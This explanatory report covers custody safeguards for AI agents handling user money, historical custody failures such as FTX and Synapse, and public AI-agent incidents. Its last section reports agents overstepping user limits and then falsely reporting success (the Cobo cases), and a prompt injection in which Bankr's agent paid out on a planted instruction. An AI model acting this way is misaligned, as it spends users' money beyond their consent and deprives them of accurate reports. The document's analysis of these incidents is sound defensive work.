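# Custody and segregation safeguards for AI agents that hold or move user money

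## How an AI agent comes to hold or move a user's money

Custody and segregation safeguards are the legal rules and technical controls that protect money while someone other than its owner holds it or can move it. Custody means holding money or assets for another person. Segregation means that the firm holding that person's money keeps it legally and physically apart from its own. Banks, brokers and lawyers have been subject to such rules for decades. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. Payment companies, brokers and crypto firms have begun to let such programs spend money only in the past two years or so.

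Even a small purchase by an agent involves several parties. The user is the person or business whose money the agent holds or moves. The operator is the firm or person that runs the agent and offers it to users, and may not be the developer of the underlying model. The custodian holds the money and may be a bank, a broker, a crypto wallet provider or sometimes the operator itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain of delegation in which the agent relies on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and perhaps other agents, each of which may depend on systems that another firm controls.

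Under Gong's definition, an AI system needs these safeguards if it can start a financial transaction or materially shape one. A simple script that can sign for a wallet may therefore need them, while even a sophisticated chatbot does not if it only explains risk reports. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower definition that covers only language-model agents that transact without a person approving each payment. Gong's definition is better for questions of custody, because an agent that asks before every purchase still carries credentials that someone could steal, and its operator may still hold the user's deposit.

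### One payment, from request to record

Suppose a user asks an agent to book two nights in a Lisbon hotel for no more than $400, on a particular card. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes this kind of process, in which the agent searches across platforms, watches prices, manages the checkout, picks the payment method and starts the transfer.

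The model receives the user's request, the operator's instructions and a list of tools. It plans by writing out what to do next, such as searching a site or opening a page. The contents of any page it opens are then added to its input, which is a single stream of text regardless of who wrote each part.

A model cannot move money by itself. Once it has picked a hotel room, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and supplies details such as the hotel to pay, the amount ($372) and the card to charge. Ordinary software reads the message and passes it to a payment service, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The tool call turns the user's loosely worded request into an exact amount and payee. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly and still get this step wrong, for instance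 by converting units incorrectly.

The payment then needs approval, which may come from the user, tapping a button on a phone, or from a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each proposed payment against fixed rules and can refuse it. The bank or card issuer also runs its own checks, which work poorly for agents. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication, meaning proof from two independent elements such as a PIN and a fingerprint, and an agent can't supply a fingerprint. Freshfields describes a workaround in which the user authenticates once and the agent then presents a token, limited in time and scope, as evidence of that authentication. Agents can also trigger fraud filters, because a burst of payment requests within seconds normally points to a stolen account, and an agent working properly can produce the same burst.

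After approval, a bank, card network or blockchain settles the payment by moving the value from payer to payee. The hotel then issues a receipt, the card issuer adds a line to the statement, the operator updates any ledger it keeps, and the agent's software may save a log of the model's inputs and outputs. Different parties keep these records for different purposes, and nothing in the payment itself ensures that they match.

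### Three arrangements

What the user could lose depends largely on where the money is held and what the agent has access to. Three arrangements cover most of the market: operator-held money, delegated access and wallet control.

With operator-held money, the user pays in advance and the operator keeps the funds, either in its own bank account or in a pooled account. A pooled account holds many users' money together, and only a ledger shows how much each user is owed. The operator and its staff can take the money because they control the account, and so can a thief who breaks into their systems. Users can also lose money without theft if the operator goes bankrupt owing more than it holds, or if the ledger is wrong. The operator can freeze a user's balance, and the bank behind a pooled account can freeze every user's balance at once.

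Under delegated access, the money stays in the user's own bank, card or brokerage account, and the agent has permission to move it. A standing permission of this kind, together with its conditions, is called a mandate. A direct debit for an electricity bill is one example. An agent's permission is often a token. Freshfields describes card networks that replace the card details with a single-purpose token on which the consumer sets spending controls, and open banking connections through which agents can start transfers directly from a bank account. Because the operator never receives the money, the money cannot become part of the operator's own funds, and if the operator goes bankrupt, the user loses the service but keeps the balance. The remaining risk is that the agent, a dishonest operator or a thief with a stolen token sends money to the wrong place, up to the permission's limit. The bank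 or broker can freeze the account, and the user can cancel the permission, but cancelling does not reverse payments already made.

Wallet control is used for cryptocurrency. A blockchain wallet has a signing key, a secret number that authorizes transfers, and the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, whoever or whatever made it. Some agents hold the key themselves, while others send requests to a service that signs for them. Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, as software in which the model either controls the key directly or has delegated authority to sign. Anyone who copies the key or persuades the agent to sign can take everything in a simple wallet. If the only copy of the key is lost, the money can't be recovered. Often nobody can freeze the money, though there are exceptions that matter for settlement.

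A label seldom shows which custody arrangement a product uses. Freshfields describes pre-funded "AI wallets" that let an agent act within a capped budget without approval of each payment. The cap limits what the agent can waste, but whether the user is also exposed to the operator's bankruptcy depends on whose account holds the money. When Robinhood (2026), the American retail broker, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May, it had each customer fund a separate account for the agent to trade from. That account is with the broker, so the company that built the agent holds none of the money. Robinhood has since announced its own agents inside its app, where the same corporate group runs the agent and looks after the money. An operator that keeps the key to a user's crypto wallet in practice holds the user's money, whether or not the arrangement meets the legal tests of custody.

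### Four dangers

The safeguards address four dangers, and a remedy for one is often useless against another.

The operator may go bankrupt, which is mainly a danger for operator-held money. Firms that run agents are often young, and one that fails can leave a shortfall between the money it holds and the money it owes users. Even if no money is missing, users may have to wait while someone works out who owns what.

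The operator may also misuse the money while it is still in business, by paying its own bills from users' balances or by lending those balances out in the hope of putting them back. The people who do this have legitimate access to the account and move the money without going through the agent, so a spending limit on the agent would not stop them.

The agent may exceed its instructions or make a mistake, such as misreading a request, acting on stale prices or sending the wrong amount. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a case in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Keeping users' money separate from the operator's does not help in such a case, because the money was in the right place until the agent moved it.

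An outsider may manipulate the agent, typically through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model in the single stream of text described above, and the model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text that merely looks like them. Mao and colleagues list several places where an attacker can plant such text, including news articles, social media posts, the names and descriptions of crypto tokens, and messages from other agents. An attacker who succeeds against a shopping or trading agent gets money directly, which gives people a reason to keep trying.

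An agent's mistaken payment and one induced by an attacker can look identical to the bank, since both arrive with valid credentials. Telling them apart takes evidence about what the agent read and why it acted. Who should be responsible for either payment is also unsettled. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* names four candidates (the user, the operator, the model's developer and the merchant) and notes that existing law was not written for this kind of delegation.

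### Reversible and final settlement

The loss from any of these dangers depends partly on whether someone can undo the payment. Ordinary money generally moves through institutions, which Marino and Juels describe as a chokepoint because a bank can halt a transaction, freeze an account and often reverse a transfer that went to the wrong recipient. Card payments have chargebacks, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the merchant after a dispute. A bank can also refund a customer from its own funds when the original money can't be recovered.

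On a blockchain, by contrast, nobody can erase or alter a transfer once enough of the computers that maintain the shared record have accepted it, and there is no central institution to ask for help. Some companies still have some control. Exchanges that swap crypto for ordinary money can refuse a customer, providers of custodial wallets hold the keys on users' behalf, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) can block addresses or freeze the tokens in them. Marino and Juels doubt how effective these controls are, because users can choose less strict exchanges and issuers or pass funds through services that hide their origin. A thief can do all of this before the victim notices.

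Some transactions can be partly undone. A share purchase that an agent makes by mistake usually stands, but the user can sell the shares at the current price and lose only the difference. Chargebacks may also work less well for agents than for people. Visa observes that dispute rules assume human speed and a single clear order, whereas agents may transact thousands of times an hour and pay other agents, which pay others in turn. Card users still have some protection after a payment, but when an agent controls a wallet, almost all protection has to come before the transaction is signed.

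### What is on offer in late 2026

All three arrangements are in use, though the published figures measure different things. The largest come from China, where Alipay, Ant Group's payment service, reported in May 2026 that its AI Pay product had handled 300 million transactions in total. Ant Group (2026) had earlier counted over 120 million in the week of 5 to 11 February, during the shopping boom around Chinese New Year, so about two fifths of the total fell in that week. People typically use it to order coffee, bubble tea and cinema tickets by speaking or typing to an app, so these totals are a poor guide to how often software spends money without someone present.

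The broker Robinhood (2026) announced in September that over 150,000 customers had agentic trading accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account. The tools provide market data as well as order entry, so not every use is a trade. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that the customer sets.

The card networks want agents to pay with the cards people already have. Mastercard prefers tokenized versions of the consumer's chosen card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), and has since formed partnerships with OpenAI and Tencent. This approach gives agents delegated access through payment systems that merchants and banks know well.

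Payments between programs have developed separately. The x402 protocol, which began at Coinbase, lets a server that charges for data answer an agent's request with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays, usually in stablecoins, and asks again. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, works similarly. After excluding the test and sham activity they identified, Visa and the data firm Artemis found that x402 had carried roughly $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, which is very little for a payment system. MPP, then a few weeks old, had settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments. Visa puts the average payment on both at a fraction of a cent, but its totals give about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP. Visa may have meant the typical payment, with a few larger ones raising the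 mean.

Industry interest is much greater than that volume suggests. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over stewardship of x402 in July with 40 member organizations, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Stripe. Google has also donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards. AP2 is mainly a way to prove permission rather than to move money. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2's digital mandates as a durable, tamper-evident record of consent.

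### From advising to acting alone

An agent may have more or less freedom within any of the three arrangements, and Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels. At level 0, the agent only advises, and a person takes every action. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits and refers exceptions to a person. At level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions within set policies, and people periodically review the results. At level 3, it runs a portfolio or a financial operation on its own, and people set only the goals and constraints.

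Products can move between these levels when the user changes a setting. Robinhood's in-app agents need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this requirement off at any time. At the company's May launch, approval for purchases on the agent's credit card was opt-in. On Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, agents can help with lending and token swaps, but the user confirms every transaction in a separate window, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. A safeguard that assumes a person will review each payment therefore works only while approval is turned on.

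Some uses only work if the user doesn't have to approve each transaction. Nobody will approve a 14-cent payment for a data request by hand, let alone a hundred million of them. Version 0.2 of AP2 adds "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent acts on instructions the user gave beforehand. Google's example is buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Robinhood plans a feature named Loops that would have the agent carry out a user's trading strategy repeatedly, around the clock. The user could then have last given consent weeks before a trade, and the agent will have read a great deal since.

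## How firms lost customers' money before AI agents

Firms that look after other people's money have often lost it. Five failures are especially relevant to AI agents, and courts, regulators and bankruptcy trustees have documented them in detail. The firms were the futures brokers Peregrine and MF Global, the crypto exchange FTX, the London arm of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and Synapse, a software company that kept the ledger for a group of American banking apps. Customers of all five had good reason to think their money was separate from the firm's own.

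These firms lost customers' money for different reasons. Peregrine's founder stole it. MF Global ran short of cash and borrowed its customers' money, and FTX did the same on a far larger scale and then hid it. At Lehman and Synapse, much of the damage came from bad records. Each cause needs its own safeguard. Peregrine's founder knew how much was missing, so a perfect ledger would not have stopped him. Synapse needed accurate records to show which bank had each user's money, even if its staff were honest.

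### Peregrine: theft behind forged statements

Peregrine Financial Group took deposits from people who traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. US law required the firm to keep those deposits in separate customer accounts. In 2012 it reported more than $220 million in one such account at U.S. Bank, but the real balance was about $5 million.

Russell Wasendorf, the founder, had been taking the money for almost twenty years. In a written confession, he said he had run out of capital and asked himself, "Should I go out of business or cheat?" He spent customers' deposits to keep the firm running and build it a new headquarters.

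The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own regulator, tried to confirm the balance by writing to the bank, but Wasendorf had given it the address of a post office box that he controlled, and he answered the letters himself. He made the bank statements with a scanner and image-editing software and let nobody else at the firm open the bank's mail. In 2011 the NFA received a genuine reply from the bank showing a balance below $10 million. Within days it received a forged correction showing more than $200 million, which its staff accepted.

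The fraud ended when the NFA began collecting balances from banks electronically, which Wasendorf could not intercept. In July 2012, soon after agreeing to the electronic checks, he attempted suicide and left the confession. A judge later sentenced him to 50 years in prison and ordered him to repay $215.5 million. Customers recovered only part of their money, starting with a payout of about $123 million in autumn 2012.

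### MF Global: borrowing under pressure

MF Global was a much larger futures broker, run by Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey. The same law applied to it, and nobody there forged a bank statement. The trouble came from a practice that was legal within limits. A broker usually leaves some of its own money in the customer accounts as a cushion, and it may withdraw that cushion but nothing more. Brokers finished calculating the size of the cushion around noon on the following business day, so a treasurer who needed cash in the afternoon was relying on the previous day's figure.

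In the last week of October 2011, MF Global announced a quarterly loss of $191.6 million, credit agencies downgraded it, and lenders wanted more collateral for its $6.3 billion bet on European government bonds. James Giddens, the trustee who liquidated the broker, found that on Wednesday 26 October its withdrawals from customer accounts exceeded the money of its own that it kept there as a cushion. On Friday 28 October, staff moved $200 million out of a customer account and sent $175 million of it to JPMorgan Chase to clear an affiliate's overdraft. After receiving the money, JPMorgan asked for written assurance that it did not belong to customers, but never got a signed copy.

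Employees at MF Global at first took the gap in customer funds for an accounting error. When they could not explain it, a rival broker dropped its plan to buy the firm, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy on 31 October. Customers were short about $1.6 billion, including about $700 million tied up in a dispute with the administrators of the firm's British affiliate.

Giddens eventually repaid customers in full, but did not finish until 2014. Corzine denied ordering any misuse of their money and in 2017 paid $5 million to settle a civil case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. Prosecutors charged no one. The limit on withdrawals had been clear, but no system applied it when employees moved money, and under pressure they could tell themselves that the money would be back by evening.

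### FTX: an exemption written into the code

FTX opened as a crypto exchange in 2019, and investors once valued it at $32 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on the exchange. The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how customers' money got from FTX to Alameda. A complaint is one side's case, but a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023 on much the same facts, after former colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him.

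FTX made unusually explicit promises about customers' assets. Under its terms of service, customers kept title to their crypto, and nobody could lend it to FTX. A policy written in August 2021 for its Bahamian affiliate called for clearly labeled customer accounts, two signatories, and written notice to the banks that the money was in trust. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried told a Senate committee that FTX regularly reconciled customers' balances against the assets it held.

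FTX had no suitable bank account when it opened, so it told customers to wire their deposits to accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a subsidiary called North Dimension. Alameda's staff entered each deposit in FTX's ledger by hand. Customers saw the correct balance when they logged in, but their dollars were mixed with Alameda's own money. FTX opened proper customer accounts around August 2020, but it never moved the old deposits into them, and some customers kept wiring money to Alameda. The total reached as much as $8 billion, which FTX's ledger recorded under the label "fiat@ftx".

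FTX's software let Alameda take other customers' crypto off the exchange without anyone's approval. The software normally checked that a customer had enough assets before it accepted an order, and it automatically sold the positions of anyone whose losses ran too high. Alameda's account had a setting called the "allow negative flag", which let it trade with assets it did not own, and FTX's engineers had exempted the account from automatic selling. Alameda could also withdraw whatever it borrowed. When it once reached its borrowing limit, Bankman-Fried had the limit raised, to many tens of billions of dollars according to the CFTC.

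FTX ran working checks on its other customers but not on Alameda, whose orders went through slightly faster as a result. Someone who tested the exchange from an ordinary account would have found nothing wrong.

In May and June 2022, crypto prices crashed and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back. Alameda had put billions into investments it could not sell quickly, so it took several billion dollars more from FTX. Caroline Ellison, then Alameda's chief executive, later admitted to staff that she, Bankman-Fried and others had decided to pay Alameda's debts with customers' assets. Researchers have since based a simulation for AI models on that decision.

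As at MF Global, a firm short of cash had a pool of customer money within reach, but FTX's executives then hid the debt. By mid-2022 the ledger showed that Alameda owed about $8 billion, more than FTX had ever earned. The executives moved the liability to an account that had the same exemptions but not Alameda's name, which Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account". He told an executive that he wasn't worried, because the debt was covered by Alameda's holdings of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created.

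On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that FTT made up much of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets. The rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its own FTT, customers rushed to withdraw, and within a week FTX had stopped paying them. As Bankman-Fried looked for a rescuer, his team's estimate of the shortfall grew from $1–2 billion to $2–4 billion and then to $8 billion, a figure the firm would have known if it had been reconciling its accounts.

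One company in the FTX group, FTX US Derivatives, seems to have kept its customers' assets safe. FTX bought it in 2021, and the CFTC regulated it. It had separate bank accounts and, as far as the CFTC knew, segregated customers' assets properly. FTX's engineers couldn't open its ledgers, though they could open those of the group's main American exchange. That exchange had a shortfall of its own, and Alameda sent it more than $185 million to cover it. The companies had the same majority owner, so separate systems and a regulator probably explain the difference, though a single case can't show which mattered more.

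FTX customers have recovered more in dollars than expected in 2022. The bankruptcy plan values each claim at prices on the day FTX filed, when one bitcoin was worth less than $17,000, and adds interest for most customers. Bitcoin passed $100,000 two years later, and people who had deposited coins missed that rise. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. A judge trimmed some of the estate's claims against Binance but let it continue seeking $1.76 billion, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*. Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence, asked the Supreme Court in September to review his case. An appeals court had already upheld an order that he forfeit $11.02 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

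### Lehman in London: whose money was in the pool

Lehman Brothers International (Europe) collapsed on 15 September 2008. British rules made it a trustee of its clients' money but let it receive that money into its own accounts and transfer the right amount to separate client accounts once a day. To calculate that amount, Lehman had to identify which receipts belonged to clients. It failed to do so on a huge scale, particularly when the clients were other companies in the Lehman group. It had set aside about $2.2 billion when it collapsed, but roughly $1 billion of that was in a German bank that Lehman owned, which also failed.

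The administrators then had to decide who could share in the pool of money in the client accounts. Suppose a firm owes two clients $100 each but has set aside $100 for the first and nothing for the second. If clients share according to what the firm set aside for them, the first gets $100 and the second gets nothing from the pool. If they share according to what it should have set aside, each gets $50, or $80 if another $60 of clients' money is found in the firm's own accounts and added to the pool.

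The UK Supreme Court chose the last of these approaches in February 2012. All five judges agreed that clients' money was held in trust from the moment Lehman received it. By three votes to two, they also decided that clients should share the pool according to what Lehman should have set aside for them, and that the pool should include any client money identifiable in Lehman's own accounts. This helped clients whose money Lehman had failed to segregate, at the expense of those whose money it had segregated correctly. A client whose money is properly segregated can therefore still take a loss because the firm mishandled other clients' money.

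The London estate eventually had enough to pay even its ordinary creditors in full, but clients had waited more than three years just to find out who was entitled to claim.

### Synapse: a ledger that matched nobody else's

Synapse Financial Technologies connected banking apps to banks. The apps dealt with customers, the banks held the money, and Synapse kept the ledger of who owned what. From 2023, Synapse also marketed a cash management program to the apps as a way to increase federal insurance on deposits by spreading them across several banks. That insurance covers bank failures, and it did not pay out because no bank failed.

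The program made the money harder to follow. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later sued Synapse, and its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) describes how money moved. A customer's wages might arrive at Evolve Bank & Trust, which also handled debit card payments. Synapse would move the wages through its brokerage subsidiary into a pooled account at another bank, such as AMG National Trust. If the customer then sent a transfer, Lineage Bank might process it. Synapse was responsible for tracking each customer's money across all these institutions.

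By September 2023 at the latest, both Synapse and Evolve knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than Synapse's ledger required. Each company blamed the other for this break, the reconciliation term for an unexplained difference. The following month, Synapse started moving customers' money out of Evolve and into the new program, so tracing the missing funds now required records from several banks.

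Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. It had a buyer, but the buyer required Synapse and Evolve to settle the deficit first, and they could not. On 11 May Evolve lost access to the Synapse dashboard that showed customers' balances. Evolve and Lineage froze every account. People could not pay their rent or buy food, and some told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that they had lost their life savings. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) describes a man who put about $53,000 into the savings app Yotta during his wife's health emergency and could not withdraw it.

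The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, as trustee. In her *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report*, McWilliams (2024) concluded that almost all the money in the accounts belonged to the apps' customers, because Synapse's contracts with the banks gave it no claim on the customers' deposits. On her reading, segregation had worked legally, so Synapse's creditors could not touch the money. But customers couldn't get at it either, because nobody knew how much belonged to each of them. Because she considered the money outside Synapse's estate, McWilliams believed she had no authority to tell the banks how to pay it out.

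McWilliams's team had trouble even reading the ledger. Only two former engineers knew the master credentials for Synapse's cloud systems, and neither had replied to her. The estate could not afford a thorough reconciliation. McWilliams knew of no shortfall in the demand deposit accounts that Synapse had opened for apps and their customers; the gap was in the pooled accounts. This is consistent with pooling being the weak point, but the demand deposit accounts held only about $6.5 million, so there were few chances for an error to show up in them.

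By the following January the banks had returned more than $192 million of the $219 million they held. *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fourteenth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2025) estimated that customers were owed $65 million to $95 million more than the banks had held, slightly above the CFPB's estimate of $60 million to $90 million. McWilliams believed that this shortfall dated from before the bankruptcy, but she could not establish where it came from. She had earlier attributed part of the uncertainty to about $31 million from interest and rebates that the banks held and that might or might not belong to customers.

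The loss fell very unevenly. AMG paid customers of twelve apps the full balances the ledger showed for them there, about $89 million to more than 85,000 people. Customers of Yotta and another app, Juno, had little at AMG and depended mostly on what other banks held. AMG suspected that the gap was at Evolve. American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* reports that the banks are still accusing each other of withholding records. The judge has since closed the bankruptcy case and allowed McWilliams to destroy her remaining data for privacy reasons, so a full explanation now looks unlikely.

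Synapse's victims may get some compensation from the government. A September 2025 court judgment imposed a $1 penalty, which allowed the CFPB to draw on a fund of fines from other companies, according to the bureau's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* case summary. On 28 November 2025 the bureau set aside $46,248,291 for the victims, according to its *Civil Penalty Fund* page. John McNamara, a former CFPB official quoted in American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*, had expected as much as $90 million.

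The CFPB has not explained why it allocated $46 million to victims of the Synapse collapse. The amount matches the shortfall reported in Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse*, which puts the total owed to customers at around $265 million, $46 million more than the banks held. But the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows that the fund had only $47.3 million available at the end of September 2025, so the bureau may have given what it had.

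Two and a half years after the freeze, there is no public sign that any of this money has reached the customers who came up short. The CFPB's *Payments to harmed consumers by case* does not list Synapse among its ongoing or closed cases. Synapse is also not among the nine cases in which the bureau expected payments to begin by September 2026, although all nine received their allocations before Synapse did.

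### The same weaknesses in agent systems

An operator that holds prepaid balances for its agent's users could repeat any of these failures, and each needs a different remedy. Guarding against theft requires evidence that the thief can't edit, such as a balance that comes straight from the bank. Preventing borrowing under pressure requires a limit that blocks the transfer itself, with no exemption for the operator's own accounts, because the people involved may sincerely intend to repay the money. Bad records require frequent reconciliation and a rule that someone must explain any discrepancy before more money moves. US regulators rewrote parts of their rules on customer money after MF Global and Peregrine, and proposed new record-keeping rules for banks after Synapse.

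The agent weaknesses in the table are analogies, not recorded incidents.

| Case | Main cause | Check that failed | Equivalent weakness in an agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine, 2012 | Theft | Regulators and auditors accepted bank statements and confirmations that had come from the firm | Users and auditors rely on balances from the operator's own dashboard, or on the agent's report of them, and nobody asks the bank or reads the blockchain |
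| MF Global, 2011 | Borrowing under pressure | The firm calculated how much it could withdraw a day late, and nothing blocked a transfer above the limit | Software approves payments against an old balance, so many fast withdrawals pass before the figure updates |
| FTX, 2022 | Borrowing under pressure, then concealment | Balance, borrowing and liquidation checks did not apply to the affiliate's account | The policy engine has an exemption for the operator or its affiliates, or staff can add one unnoticed |
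| Lehman's London arm, 2008 | Bad records and incomplete separation | The firm did not recognize much of its clients' money as theirs when it arrived | Users' deposits and the operator's revenue arrive in one account, and software sorts them later and gets some of them wrong |
| Synapse, 2024 | Bad records; source of the shortfall unknown | The ledger and the bank's records disagreed for months, and money kept moving | Only the operator's ledger shows each user's share, while the agent pays through several banks and wallets |

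## What AI agents have done wrong with money

People caused the losses at Peregrine, MF Global, FTX, Lehman and Synapse. The record for AI agents is much shorter, consisting of a handful of public incidents, all in crypto, and a growing number of experiments in which researchers put models in charge of simulated money. In the public incidents, the agent sent money to the wrong place, sometimes by mistake, sometimes because an outsider had tricked it, and sometimes because it went further than its user had allowed. None of the operators went bankrupt or took users' balances in these incidents.

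### A mistake: Lobstar Wilde

The best-known mistake is an oversized tip by an agent called Lobstar Wilde. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it in February 2026 with the OpenClaw framework. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, told it to make no mistakes, and let it post on X about its progress towards $1 million. He put more work into its personality than into guardrails, and wrote that developers should avoid telling agents what not to do. Strangers then created a memecoin (a token that trades as a joke, with no business behind it) called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts to people who asked for help.

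On 22 February an X user asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, about $300, for an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent the user 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, its entire holding.

The size of the loss depends on which price is used. ForkLog (2026) values the tokens at about $250,000, the figure the agent also posted, while SolanaFloor gives $441,000 and Marino and Juels give $450,000. All of these figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price that a sale of that size would drive down. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. Publicity then raised the price, and the same tokens were for a while worth almost $550,000. A user seeking compensation for such a transfer would first have to argue over which figure to use.

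There are two explanations of the cause. According to Pash, a tool had a name longer than the software allowed, and the resulting error ended the agent's session before it could save its working memory. After a restart, the agent recovered its personality and long-term notes from disk, but not the knowledge that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR for the tip, checked its balance, mistook the 52 million tokens it saw for the new purchase, and sent them all.

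An X user named Branch suspected an error in units. On this theory, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from another program and sent a thousand times as many. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, lists both explanations as contributing failures. But they are hard to reconcile, because a slip of three decimal places would have matched the agent's whole balance only by coincidence, whereas Pash's account explains why it sent everything. Pash was also in a better position to know, although as the developer he was not a neutral witness. The OECD's entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, whose text is AI-generated, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request for a donation, which neither account supports. The agent's own post doesn't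 settle the question either, since the agent wrote that it had tried to send four dollars, when the man had asked for 4 SOL.

No customer lost anything, because the starting money was Pash's and the tokens were a gift from people betting on the agent's fame. The same fault could still occur in an agent that manages someone's savings. According to Pash, the balance the agent read was correct. But the agent had no separate record of what the balance should have been, so it had no way to notice that 52 million was an odd number of tokens for a few dollars.

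### Manipulation: the Bankr wallets

Bankr is a platform whose agent trades crypto on ordinary-language instructions, including those in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a disguised payment instruction. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's agent mistook the reply for an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the tokens' value at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives a slightly lower figure and reports that about 80% of the money was returned and the rest remained in dispute.

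Grok responded to the puzzle as chatbots usually do, and Bankr's agent treated the reply as permission to pay because Grok's account had authority over the wallet. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or signing key. According to CryptoSlate, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing planted instructions to another. Bankr's developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent, and have since added a stronger one.

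Ownership of this money is unclear. Bankr's developer said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI do not control it. The tokens therefore belonged to a chatbot's account, and no ordinary user lost money.

A second incident later that month did affect users. An attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and the company halted transactions and promised to repay everyone in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) gives the loss as $150,000 and the total held by three addresses linked to the attacker as $440,000. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. If he is right, this is the clearest public case of people losing money because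 someone manipulated the agent that had access to it.

### Going beyond instructions: two cases from Cobo

The other two incidents involve tiny sums but are closer to what an ordinary user might encounter. Both come from Cobo, which sells crypto custody and wallets.

In the first case, which Cobo's *Silent Override* (2026) dates to 26 March, a user told an agent to open a leveraged bet on the price of bitcoin with 0.1 SOL as margin, a deposit that covers possible losses. The 0.1 SOL was worth $8.32, but the exchange, Drift, required $8.52 and rejected the order. The agent doubled the margin to 0.2 SOL, adding about forty times what was missing, when it could have reported the 20-cent gap and asked for a little more. It then told the user that the transaction had succeeded. Seven minutes later the user checked the wallet and saw that it held 0.1 SOL less than it should have. The agent said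 what it had done only when the user asked about the difference.

Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026) describes the second case. A user told an agent to spend $2 on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The user's wallet split its signing key among several parties so that none could sign alone. The agent's software assumed the agent held a complete key, and the agent wrongly concluded the wallet could not sign the order. It generated a new key and address, moved the $2 there and used it to buy the bet's tokens. Then it reported success. The user saw a balance of zero and had to ask where the money had gone. The new key existed only in the agent's temporary memory, so if the session had ended first, nobody could have recovered the tokens.

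Neither agent stole anything, and each arguably did roughly what the user wanted. But the first user had set an amount, and the second had chosen a wallet that required several parties to sign. The agents treated these conditions as obstacles. Their false reports of success did more damage than the extra spending because they gave the users no reason to check what had happened, whereas an error message would have let them decide what to do next.

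Cobo has a commercial interest in these stories, and both articles end by recommending the sort of controls that wallet companies sell. Neither article identifies the model involved. Cobo's staff came across the second case while testing agent wallets, so the "user" may have been a colleague. Cobo calls the behavior a repeatable pattern, but two cases are weak evidence for that. It blames training that rewards models for completing tasks. This is plausible, and some of the experiments below suggest the same cause, but Cobo offers no evidence about how these agents were trained.

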